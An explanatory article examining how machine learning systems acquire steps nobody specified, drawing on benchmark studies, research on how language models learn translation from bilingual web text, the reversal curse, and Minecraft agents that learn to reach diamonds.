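# Whether machine learning systems can learn unspecified sub-tasks from the internet, and what limits them

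## The question, and four ways to acquire a step nobody specified

Machine learning systems are computer programs that get most of their abilities from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. People usually give them a goal without specifying most of the steps needed to reach it. The goal "make paperclips", for example, doesn't mention getting iron out of ore, turning the iron into steel, drawing the steel into wire or bending the wire. Getting the iron out takes a furnace, a source of carbon and a good deal of know-how. If a machine with that goal ever got as far as the ore, where would it have learned to smelt it?

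The example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which imagined a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people in practically every field, whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's argument was about the machine's motives and took its competence for granted. Existing systems make it possible to study the separate question of how a machine would acquire that competence.

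A *sub-task* is a step that a system cannot skip on the way to a goal. It is *unspecified* if neither the designers nor the user described it to the system. Few sub-tasks can go unspecified in a hand-written program. The *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, an explainer on the blog Cold Takes, notes that an ordinary programmer who wants a computer to play tic-tac-toe well must give it precise instructions. A hand-written paperclip program would likewise need a smelting routine, and somebody who understood smelting would have to write it. Machine learning instead searches over possible programs, so a program can end up with abilities that nobody wrote into it.

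In most of the systems discussed here, training does this by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, which normally stay fixed after release. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data, much of it from the web. The *context* is the text and images available to a model while it works, which it can use without any change to its weights. An *agent* is a model that acts in a loop: it takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.

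### Knowing that a step exists, and knowing how to do it

A system can lack a step either because it doesn't know the job includes it, or because it knows that but doesn't know how to carry it out. Knowledge of how to do something, as opposed to knowledge of facts, is called *procedural knowledge*.

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, and its examples show both failures. Asked how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, said to sift the flour several times and store it in an airtight container, but left out the cornstarch that the conversion requires. Asked how to blur the background in Zoom's mobile app, the same model directed the user to the right menu but then said to pick a replacement picture, which is closer to knowing the step but carrying it out incorrectly.

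Test scores also suggest that a model can write passable plans while doing no better than chance at identifying what is missing from someone else's. In one test, the researchers removed a step from a plan, marked the gap and offered four candidates to fill it, so guessing would score 25%. Cohere's Command A model chose correctly 59.1% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B 24.9%. When the two models wrote whole plans from scratch, an automated judge found 67.4% of Command A's plans and 66.2% of Qwen3 14B's free of fatal faults.

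*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on 205 scenarios, each pairing a simple request with an unstated requirement, such as a privacy boundary, that the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Many of these requirements are limits on how to do a job more than steps in it, but as with unspecified steps, the agent has to notice them without being told.

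### Four routes

The most familiar route is pretraining. A model that learns to predict the next word of a metallurgy textbook stores some of what the textbook describes in its weights, and nobody has to choose smelting as a topic. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compared pairs of models with the same architecture. One model in each pair learned from text older than 1931, and the other from web text, which includes computer code. Both were shown a few Python functions and asked to write new ones. The web-trained models did far better. The old-text models managed only one-line programs and small edits to the examples they were shown. One saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

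Some of that gap comes from noisy text. In a controlled experiment, models trained on conventional machine scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Scan quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because books from 1930 contain nothing about Python.

A system can also read about a step while it works, using the page in its context without any change to its weights. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives models the documentation for a drone delivery service called SkyNet Logistics, including its commands for navigation, payload and safety. The model has to turn an operator's plain request into the right commands. Often the agent has to find the documentation itself. In the usual procedure, described in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,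 2026), the agent sends a query to a search engine, gets back links with short snippets, opens some of the pages and extracts what it needs. Models have only recently become good at following written directions. In *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020), the best model scored 12% on new language tasks when given only a description, against an estimated 42% for people.

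Practice needs no text. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a mobile robot that wanders about and learns to predict what each of its actions will do. Those predictions then help it learn which actions lead to a goal. A robot could in principle learn smelting this way, though it would damage some furnaces. Practice changes the weights only if the results are used in training, not if the agent just records in its context or a file of notes that the last attempt failed. Practice matters most where the internet has no guide, as with an obscure board game.

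The fourth route is *fine-tuning*, in which someone trains a released model further on a smaller set of data, changing its weights. Rahmani and colleagues needed a cheap judge for their plans, so they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 82,000 verdicts from OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 about whether a plan contained a fatal fault. The small model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a test set, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that fine-tuning on period text significantly improved the otherwise weak Qwen 2.5 7B. In both cases people chose the material for a purpose, so of the four routes, this is the one where the claim that nobody specified the step is most open to doubt.

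### NELL, an early attempt

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began learning from the web around the clock at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010, well before any of these models existed. Mitchell and colleagues gave it a starting list of categories (athlete, sport) and relations (which athlete plays which sport), about a dozen examples of each, and 500 million web pages. On every cycle, NELL proposed new beliefs, checked them against one another and retrained its reading modules on the results. By July 2017 it had about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. It also proposed new relations, such as which clothes go with which, and 62 entered the system after a person filtered the candidates. Among its most confident answers, over 95% of the rivers and body parts were right, but well under half of the machine learning authors were. NELL also wrongly generalised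 that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team, so it put "cloud layer" in the same category as "quarterback" and had no easy way to detect the error.

All of this knowledge was factual. NELL could store steel as the material of garage doors, but it had no methods for representing or reasoning about time, and a procedure is a series of steps in time. It also could not improve some parts of itself by learning, including its method for finding noun phrases. It kept searching for new countries for a year after it had stopped finding any. *Breaking the Mold of Machine Learning* (Etzioni, 2018), a commentary published with the paper, praised the project and noted that NELL still could not take on harder learning tasks as time went on. NELL might well have learned that paperclips contain steel and that steel contains iron, but it probably could not have represented that the furnace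 step comes before the wire-making step.

### Telling learning from prior knowledge

When a current model correctly explains smelting after a web search, it may have learned the method from the search or earlier, in training. The basic check is to run the task with and without the source. Dou and colleagues did this with documents written so that pretraining could not supply the answers. Experts invented some of the content, including the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts and definitions for some, and drew the rest from very new and obscure material. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models they tested, solved 23.7% of 1,899 tasks with the documents and under 1% without them. Nearly everything it got right therefore came from reading the documents, but it still failed about three quarters of the tasks even though the documents contained all the necessary information.

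Tests built on real facts are harder to interpret. BrowseComp is a set of questions meant to require long web browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Six models averaged 26.1%. The researchers then gave the same six a search tool, over a library from which they had removed every page that supported the right answer, and the average fell to 6.2%. A tester who used that search as the baseline for performance without the source would credit the source with much that the models already knew.

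Another safeguard is to use material newer than the model. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test. All eleven models scored below 2% without search and between 28% and 43% with it. Human searchers solved 31% of these questions, compared with 30% for BrowseComp, so the models' low scores were probably not just due to harder questions. The researchers also left out famous events, because updates after pretraining can add prominent news to a model's weights within days.

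Rahmani and colleagues repeated their tests on 214 wikiHow procedures from 2026. Average scores for identifying missing or wrong steps changed by at most 1.4 points, but scores fell by 8.3 points for putting steps in order and by 16.2 for writing a whole plan. The researchers take the stable scores and rankings as a sign that memorisation had limited influence. The drop in whole-plan scores leaves some doubt about this, although they also note that the old and new sets were compiled differently.

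*Contamination* means that a test is spoiled because the answers were in the model's training data or the model can find them online. It is hard to prevent. Levine and colleagues tried to filter out all training text later than 1930, but their model still had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Search agents can also find answers during the test. An agent that looks up how to smelt ore has done what its user wanted, but one that finds the answer key to a smelting exam may have learned nothing about smelting.

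Wang and colleagues looked for such leaks in six sets of medical questions. They distinguished search results whose addresses point to the test, pages that contain the question's wording, and pages that contain both question and answer. In MedMCQA, an older set, agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimated that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The agent Tongyi Deep Research scored 72.5% on MedMCQA with search off and 87.3% with it on. It scored 90.2% on the questions where no test-related address turned up. Those questions are a different mix, so the comparison is rough, but leaked answers do not seem to be the main reason search helped.

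### What to compare across cases

A translation system and a robot can be compared on four things: what people told the system, what it had to find out, how often it succeeded, and where it failed. The success rate needs the most care because it depends heavily on the scoring. In Rahmani and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of shuffled steps for 63.0% of procedures, and for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The judge passed 92.1% of the full plans that the same model wrote, though nobody carried out any of them. Exact order is a strict standard, since some steps can be swapped without harm, while the judge only checks whether a plan has a fatal fault.

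It can be just as easy to misread where an agent failed. *LiveBrowseComp* used the agents' search records to check what happened after an agent retrieved a page that supported the right answer. In all four models examined, the agent used that evidence within its next three rounds less than a third of the time. A success rate alone would not distinguish failures to use the evidence from failures to find it.

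## Translation: a skill picked up from web text during training

Language models could translate a little before anyone tried to teach them. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of web pages, and the model could turn French into rough English even though OpenAI had filtered out pages that were not in English. Researchers have since worked out which kinds of page this skill comes from and what happens to it when those pages are missing. Translation is therefore a good first case of learning a sub-task through pretraining.

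### Why predicting the next word can teach a task

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the *loss*:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token in the training text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, three bits if 1/8, and ten bits if 1/1024.

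Lowering the loss means choosing the weights that make the observed text most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains the method with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. That result is most probable if the coin's chance of heads is 17/20, so that is the estimate. Training a language model means estimating billions of weights instead of one number.

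Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The cat is sleeping" followed by "Le chat dort". Two models are given the English and must predict the French. Both can write French, but only one can translate. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next word | Model that cannot translate | Cost | Model that can translate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
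| chat | 1/1024 | 10 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| dort | 1/64 | 6 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Whole sentence | | 19 bits | | 4 bits |

After "Le", the first model can predict that a noun is likely, but many nouns would fit. The second model uses "cat" to narrow them down, and its total loss on the sentence is 15 bits lower than the first model's.

Nothing in the training procedure labels this as translation. The procedure makes small changes to the weights that would have lowered the loss on the text it has just processed, such as making "chat" more probable after "cat". Memorising this pair of sentences would help only if the same pair came up again, whereas a general link between the two languages helps on every page where French follows its English original. Training on many such pages therefore favours the general skill.

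*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, makes the argument more formally. A conventional translation system trains on pairs of sentences, and its loss adds up the same kind of terms as a language model's, but only for the words of the translation. Whenever a web page contains both sentences, those terms are already part of the language model's sum. Weights that made the whole sum as small as possible would therefore make the translation part as small as possible too. Real training runs don't reach that minimum. In the paper's preliminary experiments, models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training.

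Translated sentences are a tiny part of the sum, but they can still have an effect, partly because the model has already learned a lot of other things by the time it is trained on them. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2021) studied words such as "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain settings, for example after "not" or "hardly". The rarer the setting, the fewer examples of it the models needed (the correlation between frequency and examples needed was 0.89). By the time a rare setting turned up, the models had already learned from the common ones and had been trained on more English in general. Similarly, a model that can already write English and some French presumably has less left to learn from translated sentences.

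In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked how the skill developed by training a model with 1.7 billion weights on nine languages, saving 200 snapshots along the way and testing each on translating single words. Early snapshots mostly copied either the word in question or one of the examples in the prompt. Copying the word in question was correct for the 4.4% of test pairs that were identical in both languages, but copying could also cause errors. When asked for the French translation of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model copied the opening "irr" and continued to "irréparable".

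After about 11 billion tokens, the model began to correctly translate words that shared no tokens with their translations. It finished at 32.1% accuracy, with training still far from complete. The researchers also built hybrid models by combining the final model's lower and upper layers with the middle layers of an earlier snapshot. A hybrid with middle layers from about halfway through training reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. The part of the network that links meanings across languages had therefore largely formed before this was visible in the model's own translations.

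### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored

Most of the scores below are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one in words and short phrases. Good systems of the time scored roughly 35 to 45 on these tests.

For GPT-2, OpenAI collected 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Radford and colleagues removed the non-English pages, then ran a language detector on the rest and found about 10 megabytes of French. Earlier researchers had typically used about 500 times as much to build translation systems without paired sentences. The French remained because it appeared within English pages. One page quoted a Canadian candidate's post in French and then translated it, and another compared the word "perfume" unfavourably with "parfum".

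The researchers gave GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU translating into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its entry in an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 translating from French into English, where it could rely on its much better English. The best system built without paired sentences scored 33.5.

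GPT-3 followed in 2020, with over a hundred times as many weights and a training set that was 93% English by word count. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives its scores with only an instruction in the prompt and with 64 worked examples as well:

| Direction | Instruction only | With examples | Best system trained on paired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
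| French to English | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 39.5 | 39.9 |

GPT-3 appears to beat the best system trained for translation from French to English, but OpenAI's researchers suspected they had missed stronger competitors. The jump in the Romanian-to-English score is more informative, because sixty-four sentence pairs fill only a page or two, far too little to teach anyone Romanian. The examples must mostly have shown the model what the user wanted, and it must already have learned to translate during training.

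Other results support this reading. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) started from GPT-3 models that translated into English much better than into French. The researchers trained the models further on a small set of their own translations, paired with the originals. After two passes through this set, the models scored higher when translating into French than into English. So little training is unlikely to have taught them to translate into French, so they had probably learned it in pretraining.

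These scores are now only of historical interest. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), citing work from 2023, says that language models have overtaken conventional translation systems. Small models can still fail to use what they have learned. The 2026 paper reports that Google's Gemma 2 2B hallucinated in 19.15% of its translations, and that fine-tuning on 20,000 randomly chosen examples cut this to 3.62%.

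### Taking the accidental translations out

If a model learns to translate from translated sentences on web pages, it should translate badly when trained without those pages. Briakou, Cherry and Foster tested this on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023).

A language tagger first searched the 780 billion tokens of training text for pieces that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, which made up 1.4% of the total. A second program then searched those pieces for sentences with the same meaning in both languages. It found at least one such pair in 0.34% of the training text, and over 30 million pairs in total. Each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs, and the best-represented had more than a million. The true number is probably higher, because the search ignored translations of single words and pairs that did not involve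 English.

The pairs were also good enough to learn from. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million French-English pairs from PaLM's data scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same system trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard collection.

Retraining PaLM without the pairs would have been extremely expensive, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on a sample of the same data. In one version they replaced the examples containing translation pairs, 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. The scores below are for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

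| Model | Prompt | All data | Without translation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | Instruction only | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion weights | Five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion weights | Instruction only | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion weights | Five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The pairs helped the small model a great deal and the larger one much less. Even an 8-billion-weight model trained only on text the filters classed as English scored 17.3 with an instruction alone. Briakou and colleagues thought it plausible either that larger models can learn to translate from weaker hints, such as words that look alike in two languages, or that they make better use of the few pairs the filters missed. The 17.3 came entirely from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which fits either explanation.

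Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with newer data and separated bilingual pages by type. They trained twelve models of 1.35 billion weights, each on English and one of German, Spanish or French. Bilingual documents made up about 2% of the text, and removing them cut the average score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Only 14% of those documents contained real translations. Restoring only these, roughly 0.3% of the training text, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring instead the larger group of pages that mix two languages without translating, such as forum threads and Pinterest boards, raised it to 12.4.

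The useful pages were ordinary ones that nobody had written to teach a machine. Many were records of doctoral theses with an abstract in each language, and others were online dictionaries, software manuals and Airbnb listings.

Without the bilingual documents, a model asked for German produced it only 43.6% of the time, and otherwise usually repeated the English. When it did produce German, it got the gist but lost detail. For example, it turned "his kids and his wife" into "his family and his wife", and dropped "immediately" from a sentence about when students should get a grant. Shao and colleagues found that whole sentences with the same meaning still had similar internal representations across languages, but the representations of single words matched much less closely. Scores on reasoning tests in each language hardly changed.

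*Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) showed that placing sentences next to their translations helps models learn to translate, apart from any difference in the quality of translated pages. The researchers trained two models of 1.1 billion weights on the same text, including millions of translated sentences. For one model, each sentence stood next to its translation. For the other, they shuffled the English sentences so that each foreign sentence stood next to an unrelated one. From English to Indonesian, the first model scored 21.95 BLEU and the second 1.98. From Indonesian to English, the scores were 27.48 and 14.69. This is roughly what the loss formula predicts, since an English sentence can lower the loss on its translation only when both are in the context together. The second model's 14.69 shows that models can learn something about translation even when sentences don't appear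 alongside their translations.

In a similar test, *OpenSeal* (2026) replaced the Southeast Asian side of translation pairs that developers had deliberately added with unrelated text in the same languages. Scores for translation out of English fell from 31.12 to 22.03, and scores for translation into English fell from 38.04 to 23.19.

Models can translate even when their training text contains no translated sentences, as Fu, Liu and colleagues observe in *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*. Much of this remaining ability seems to come from text that places single words beside their translations.

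### Rare words and rare languages

The loss formula also suggests that this kind of learning will be weak for rare patterns, since a pattern that appears in only three places contributes three terms to the sum, compared with a million for one that appears in a million places. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) likewise found that models answer a factual question correctly more often when more documents in the training data are relevant to it. The "long tail" is the very large number of facts that only a few documents mention.

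Translation also depends on how much text in a language the training data contains. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-3 did well on the few languages best represented in its training data. In PaLM's training data, the amount of ordinary text in a language had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of translation pairs, so a language with few web pages tends to have little of either.

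Qorib and colleagues tested how well a model translated single words when they had added no translation pairs to its training text. For each Chinese and Indonesian word in their tests, they counted how often it appeared in the training text and checked whether it ever appeared within the same 2,048 tokens as its English translation. The model was more likely to translate a word correctly if the two had appeared together. How often a word appears therefore doesn't fully explain whether the model can translate it, because some appearances help much more than others.

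Larger models have reduced this problem a good deal. Briakou and colleagues give scores for translation into English, with five examples in the prompt, for their 8-billion-weight model and for PaLM itself:

| Languages, by amount of training text | 8 billion weights | 540 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| High (such as French) | 30.4 | 40.6 |
| Medium (such as Korean) | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Low (such as Lao) | 6.6 | 35.4 |

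The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from about 24 points to about 5. PaLM also trained on far more text, so its larger number of weights does not explain all of the change. Even the languages with the fewest translation pairs in this comparison had thousands of them. Scale seems to lower the number of examples a model needs, but there is little reason to think it lowers that number to zero. For a language with almost nothing online, a different approach is to put a grammar book in the model's context.

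The same probably holds for making things. A large model should have learned the basic steps of smelting iron because many web pages describe them, but it may not have learned the right settings for a particular old furnace, which may appear on two pages or none.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes in detail. Every sentence about Daphne Barrington put her name first, including one that introduced her as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the researchers gave a model the description and had it supply the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

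The loss formula may explain this. A sentence that puts the name first contributes a term for predicting the description from the name but none for predicting the name from the description, so training on it does not directly reward the second prediction. A person who learns who directed a film can usually name the director when given the film and the film when given the director, but the formula does not guarantee that a model can.

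Qorib and colleagues found something similar in translation. They finished a model's training with sentence pairs that always went from English to Indonesian, and it scored 44.19 BLEU in that direction and 0.07 in reverse. A model trained only from Indonesian to English scored 41.91 in that direction and 0.02 in reverse. Examples in the prompt did not help. Training on pairs in all directions gave scores of about 35 in both.

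Qorib and colleagues suggest a link with the reversal curse, but that may not fully explain the result. The same kind of model scored 2.49 and 1.52 in these two directions without any added pairs, so the one-way models did worse in reverse than if they had never seen the pairs, and they often produced nonsense. This looks more like damage to an existing ability than a failure to extend a new one.

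One-way recall could matter for unspecified steps because planning often works backwards from a goal. A system that needs iron has to recall the process from the product, while a text may only describe what happens when someone heats ore with carbon. The web surely describes smelting in both orders many times, but rare processes are more of a worry. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to account for most mentions while most items are rare. A fact mentioned only a few times may well appear in only one order.

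Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This helped a lot on reversed questions, and it also improved results on standard tests when the amount of original text was held equal. Another approach changes what the model predicts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Meta's Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text instead of only continuing it. On one set of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

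So developers can reduce the reversal curse by changing the training. More data alone helps only with facts that appear in both orders. These experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they don't show how often a current frontier model fails on a reversed fact.

### Was the task specified after all?

One could object that translation was never an unspecified task, because the training data contained millions of worked examples that taught the model to translate, even if by accident. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, describes the training text as full of "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

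The objection is largely right about how the skill arises. The formal argument from the loss depends on the training text containing examples of translation, and small models lose most of the skill without them. But a task is specified only if the designers or the user described it to the system. The students who wrote thesis abstracts in two languages were not describing a task to GPT-2, and its designers had tried to keep French out. If every example on the web counted as a specification, then nothing a machine learned from the internet, including smelting, could count as unspecified.

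The models do not seem to have only repeated translations stored from training, which makes the objection less serious. According to *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, checks on GPT-3 found virtually none of the standard English-French test in its training data. Körner and colleagues' model also shifted from copying towards linking words that look nothing alike.

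A better reason for caution is that the prompt in these tests always asked for a translation, so the models never had to notice that a job required one. An agent that has to find out how a French factory draws its wire would need to notice this as well as know how to translate. The experiments provide good evidence about where models get the ability to translate, but very little about whether they can recognize when they need it.

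Newer models are also a less clean test. Qorib and colleagues note that developers of some recent multilingual models, such as Tower, deliberately include translation tasks in training, so the objection is correct for those models.

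## Minecraft: finding the unstated steps to a diamond

In the translation tests, the prompt always named the task. "Get a diamond", the goal of many experiments with the video game Minecraft, leaves out nearly everything a player has to do. Minecraft takes place in a world of blocks, which players dig up and turn into tools and other items. A player starts with nothing. Diamonds lie deep underground and mining one takes an iron pickaxe, so the player has to work up to iron first:

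1. Chop down a tree for logs, turn the logs into planks and some of the planks into sticks.
2. Make a crafting table from planks, and use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe, and make a stone pickaxe.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe.
5. Build a furnace from cobblestone, and smelt the ore into iron ingots.
6. Make an iron pickaxe, dig down and find a diamond.

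Researchers usually count 12 items along the way, from the first log to the diamond.

Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a small version of the paperclip machine's problem with iron. It is easier than the real problem, because smelting in Minecraft takes only ore, fuel and a furnace, and it is much easier to measure. Each game can start in a new, randomly generated world, so an agent cannot memorise where anything is. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025).

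### Learning from video without the keystrokes

The internet has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos show the player's screen, not the keys the player pressed. A model could learn from them what smelting looks like without learning how to do it. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI addressed this by training a separate model to guess the keys.

The researchers first paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. They trained an *inverse dynamics model* on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the player's action at each moment from the video. This is easier than deciding what to do next, because the video also shows what happened afterwards. If the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse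 movement on recordings kept out of training. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been nearly as useful.

The researchers then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They removed segments with logos, players' faces or other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of this with its guesses. A second model, with half a billion weights, then learned to predict each action from the frames up to that point. Its loss has the same form as a language model's, with actions in place of words:

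loss = − Σ log p(action | all frames so far)

Nothing in the sum refers to a goal. The model learned to chop trees because the players in the videos did. It would have been very unlikely to discover this by chance, since getting one log takes about 60 consecutive presses of the attack button. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would manage that about once in a quintillion attempts.

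The model also learned to make planks and crafting tables, though it averaged only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training on recordings of contractors building simple houses, it also made stone tools. To get further, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a reward more likely. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. One that started from the video model learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but not to smelt the ore. The video model had trained on examples of players smelting, but it was probably so unlikely to try smelting that the agent never got a reward for it.

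A third agent got past smelting. Before reinforcement learning, its model had trained further on videos of the opening minutes of games. After about 1.3 million practice games of ten minutes each, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively.

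While an agent is learning to collect logs, training can erase its ability to do later steps before it reaches them. The researchers therefore penalised the agent for behaving too differently from the video model. Without the penalty, it got no further than making crafting tables.

Baker and colleagues suggest the method could work wherever there is plenty of unlabelled video, which might include tutorials for office software or footage of people for robots to learn from.

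### Wikis, forums and a model that already knew the game

Written sources can include explicit rules that a video only shows. *MineDojo* (2022) collected YouTube videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts about Minecraft into one knowledge base, along with thousands of tasks described in plain language. This was a resource for building agents more than an answer to how they should learn, because an agent still has to turn a wiki page into keypresses. Such material can be used to score an agent's attempts. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, 2025), several groups, including the MineDojo researchers, based rewards on how well the picture on the screen matches the words of a goal. Such a reward removes the need to write a separate scoring rule for each task.

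*Voyager* (2023) relied on what OpenAI's GPT-4 had already learned, without changing the model's weights. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes how Voyager divided the work among three agents. One picks the next task based on the surroundings and the inventory, and another writes a program to carry it out. A critic then checks for problems, such as too little iron for a sword, or a plan to make a copper sword when the game had no such item. Voyager retries failed tasks using the critic's feedback and saves successful programs in a library of skills that later programs can call.

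Voyager learns through practice without changing its model's weights, so new skills do not overwrite old ones, which was a risk in VPT's training. It could also reuse its skill library for new tasks in a new world.

Voyager also had less to learn. Its programs used Mineflayer, a software library that gives Minecraft bots ready-made commands for actions such as walking to a place or digging up a block. GPT-4 needed the knowledge that a stone pickaxe comes before iron ore, but it did not have to learn the mouse movements. Voyager's designers also wrote the prompt for choosing tasks to focus on resources from wood up to diamond, which gave GPT-4 the general direction of the chain.

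### Diamonds without human data

DreamerV3, an agent from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, collected diamonds without using videos, wikis or a language model (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Its *world model* learns from play to predict what each action will lead to. A second network estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and a third chooses actions. These two networks train on sequences that the world model generates, so the agent gets a lot of practice from each hour of real play.

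All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, according to the 2025 *Nature* version of *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. VPT had trained on video for nine days on 720 processors, then used 194,000 hours of play for reinforcement learning.

These figures understate the value of the videos, because DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game. It could craft an item with a single command, while VPT had to drag the ingredients around a menu with the mouse. Blocks were also set to break faster for DreamerV3, because an agent acting partly at random would hardly ever hold a button down for hundreds of steps. Baker and colleagues found that, with the ordinary controls, an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning never learned to collect logs reliably.

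The videos therefore spared the system a search that would probably have been hopeless with real mouse and keyboard controls. A system could find the order of the steps without the internet, at least when the controls were simple and each new item brought a reward. Practice is also much cheaper in a game than with real ore and furnaces.

### How much of the chain people specified

The rewards give reason to doubt that all of these steps were unspecified. For VPT's reinforcement learning, the researchers worked backwards from a diamond pickaxe, listing the three diamonds and two sticks it requires, then the iron pickaxe needed to mine the diamonds, and so on, until they had 15 items, each with a reward. A log earned an eighth of a point and an iron pickaxe four points. A system given only the final goal would have had to do this planning itself. DreamerV3 also got rewards for the 12 items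 on the way to a diamond.

A reward for building a furnace marks the step as worth doing but leaves the method open, so these sub-tasks were partly specified. VPT's training on video had no such rewards, which makes its planks and crafting tables better examples of unspecified steps than its diamonds.

Dreamer 4, DreamerV3's successor, got even more help. It learned from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings, then practised inside its own world model without playing the real game until the test. There, it followed a list of 25 instructions that people had written, beginning with mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games.

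Hafner and colleagues also tested how much it helped to tell the agent which step to work on. They compared two versions that had the same world model and learned by imitating the recordings. The version with task instructions made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games, and the version without them in 0.1%. For iron ingots, the figures were 27.8% and 1.2%. Most of this agent's progress past iron ore therefore depended on people having worked out the steps.

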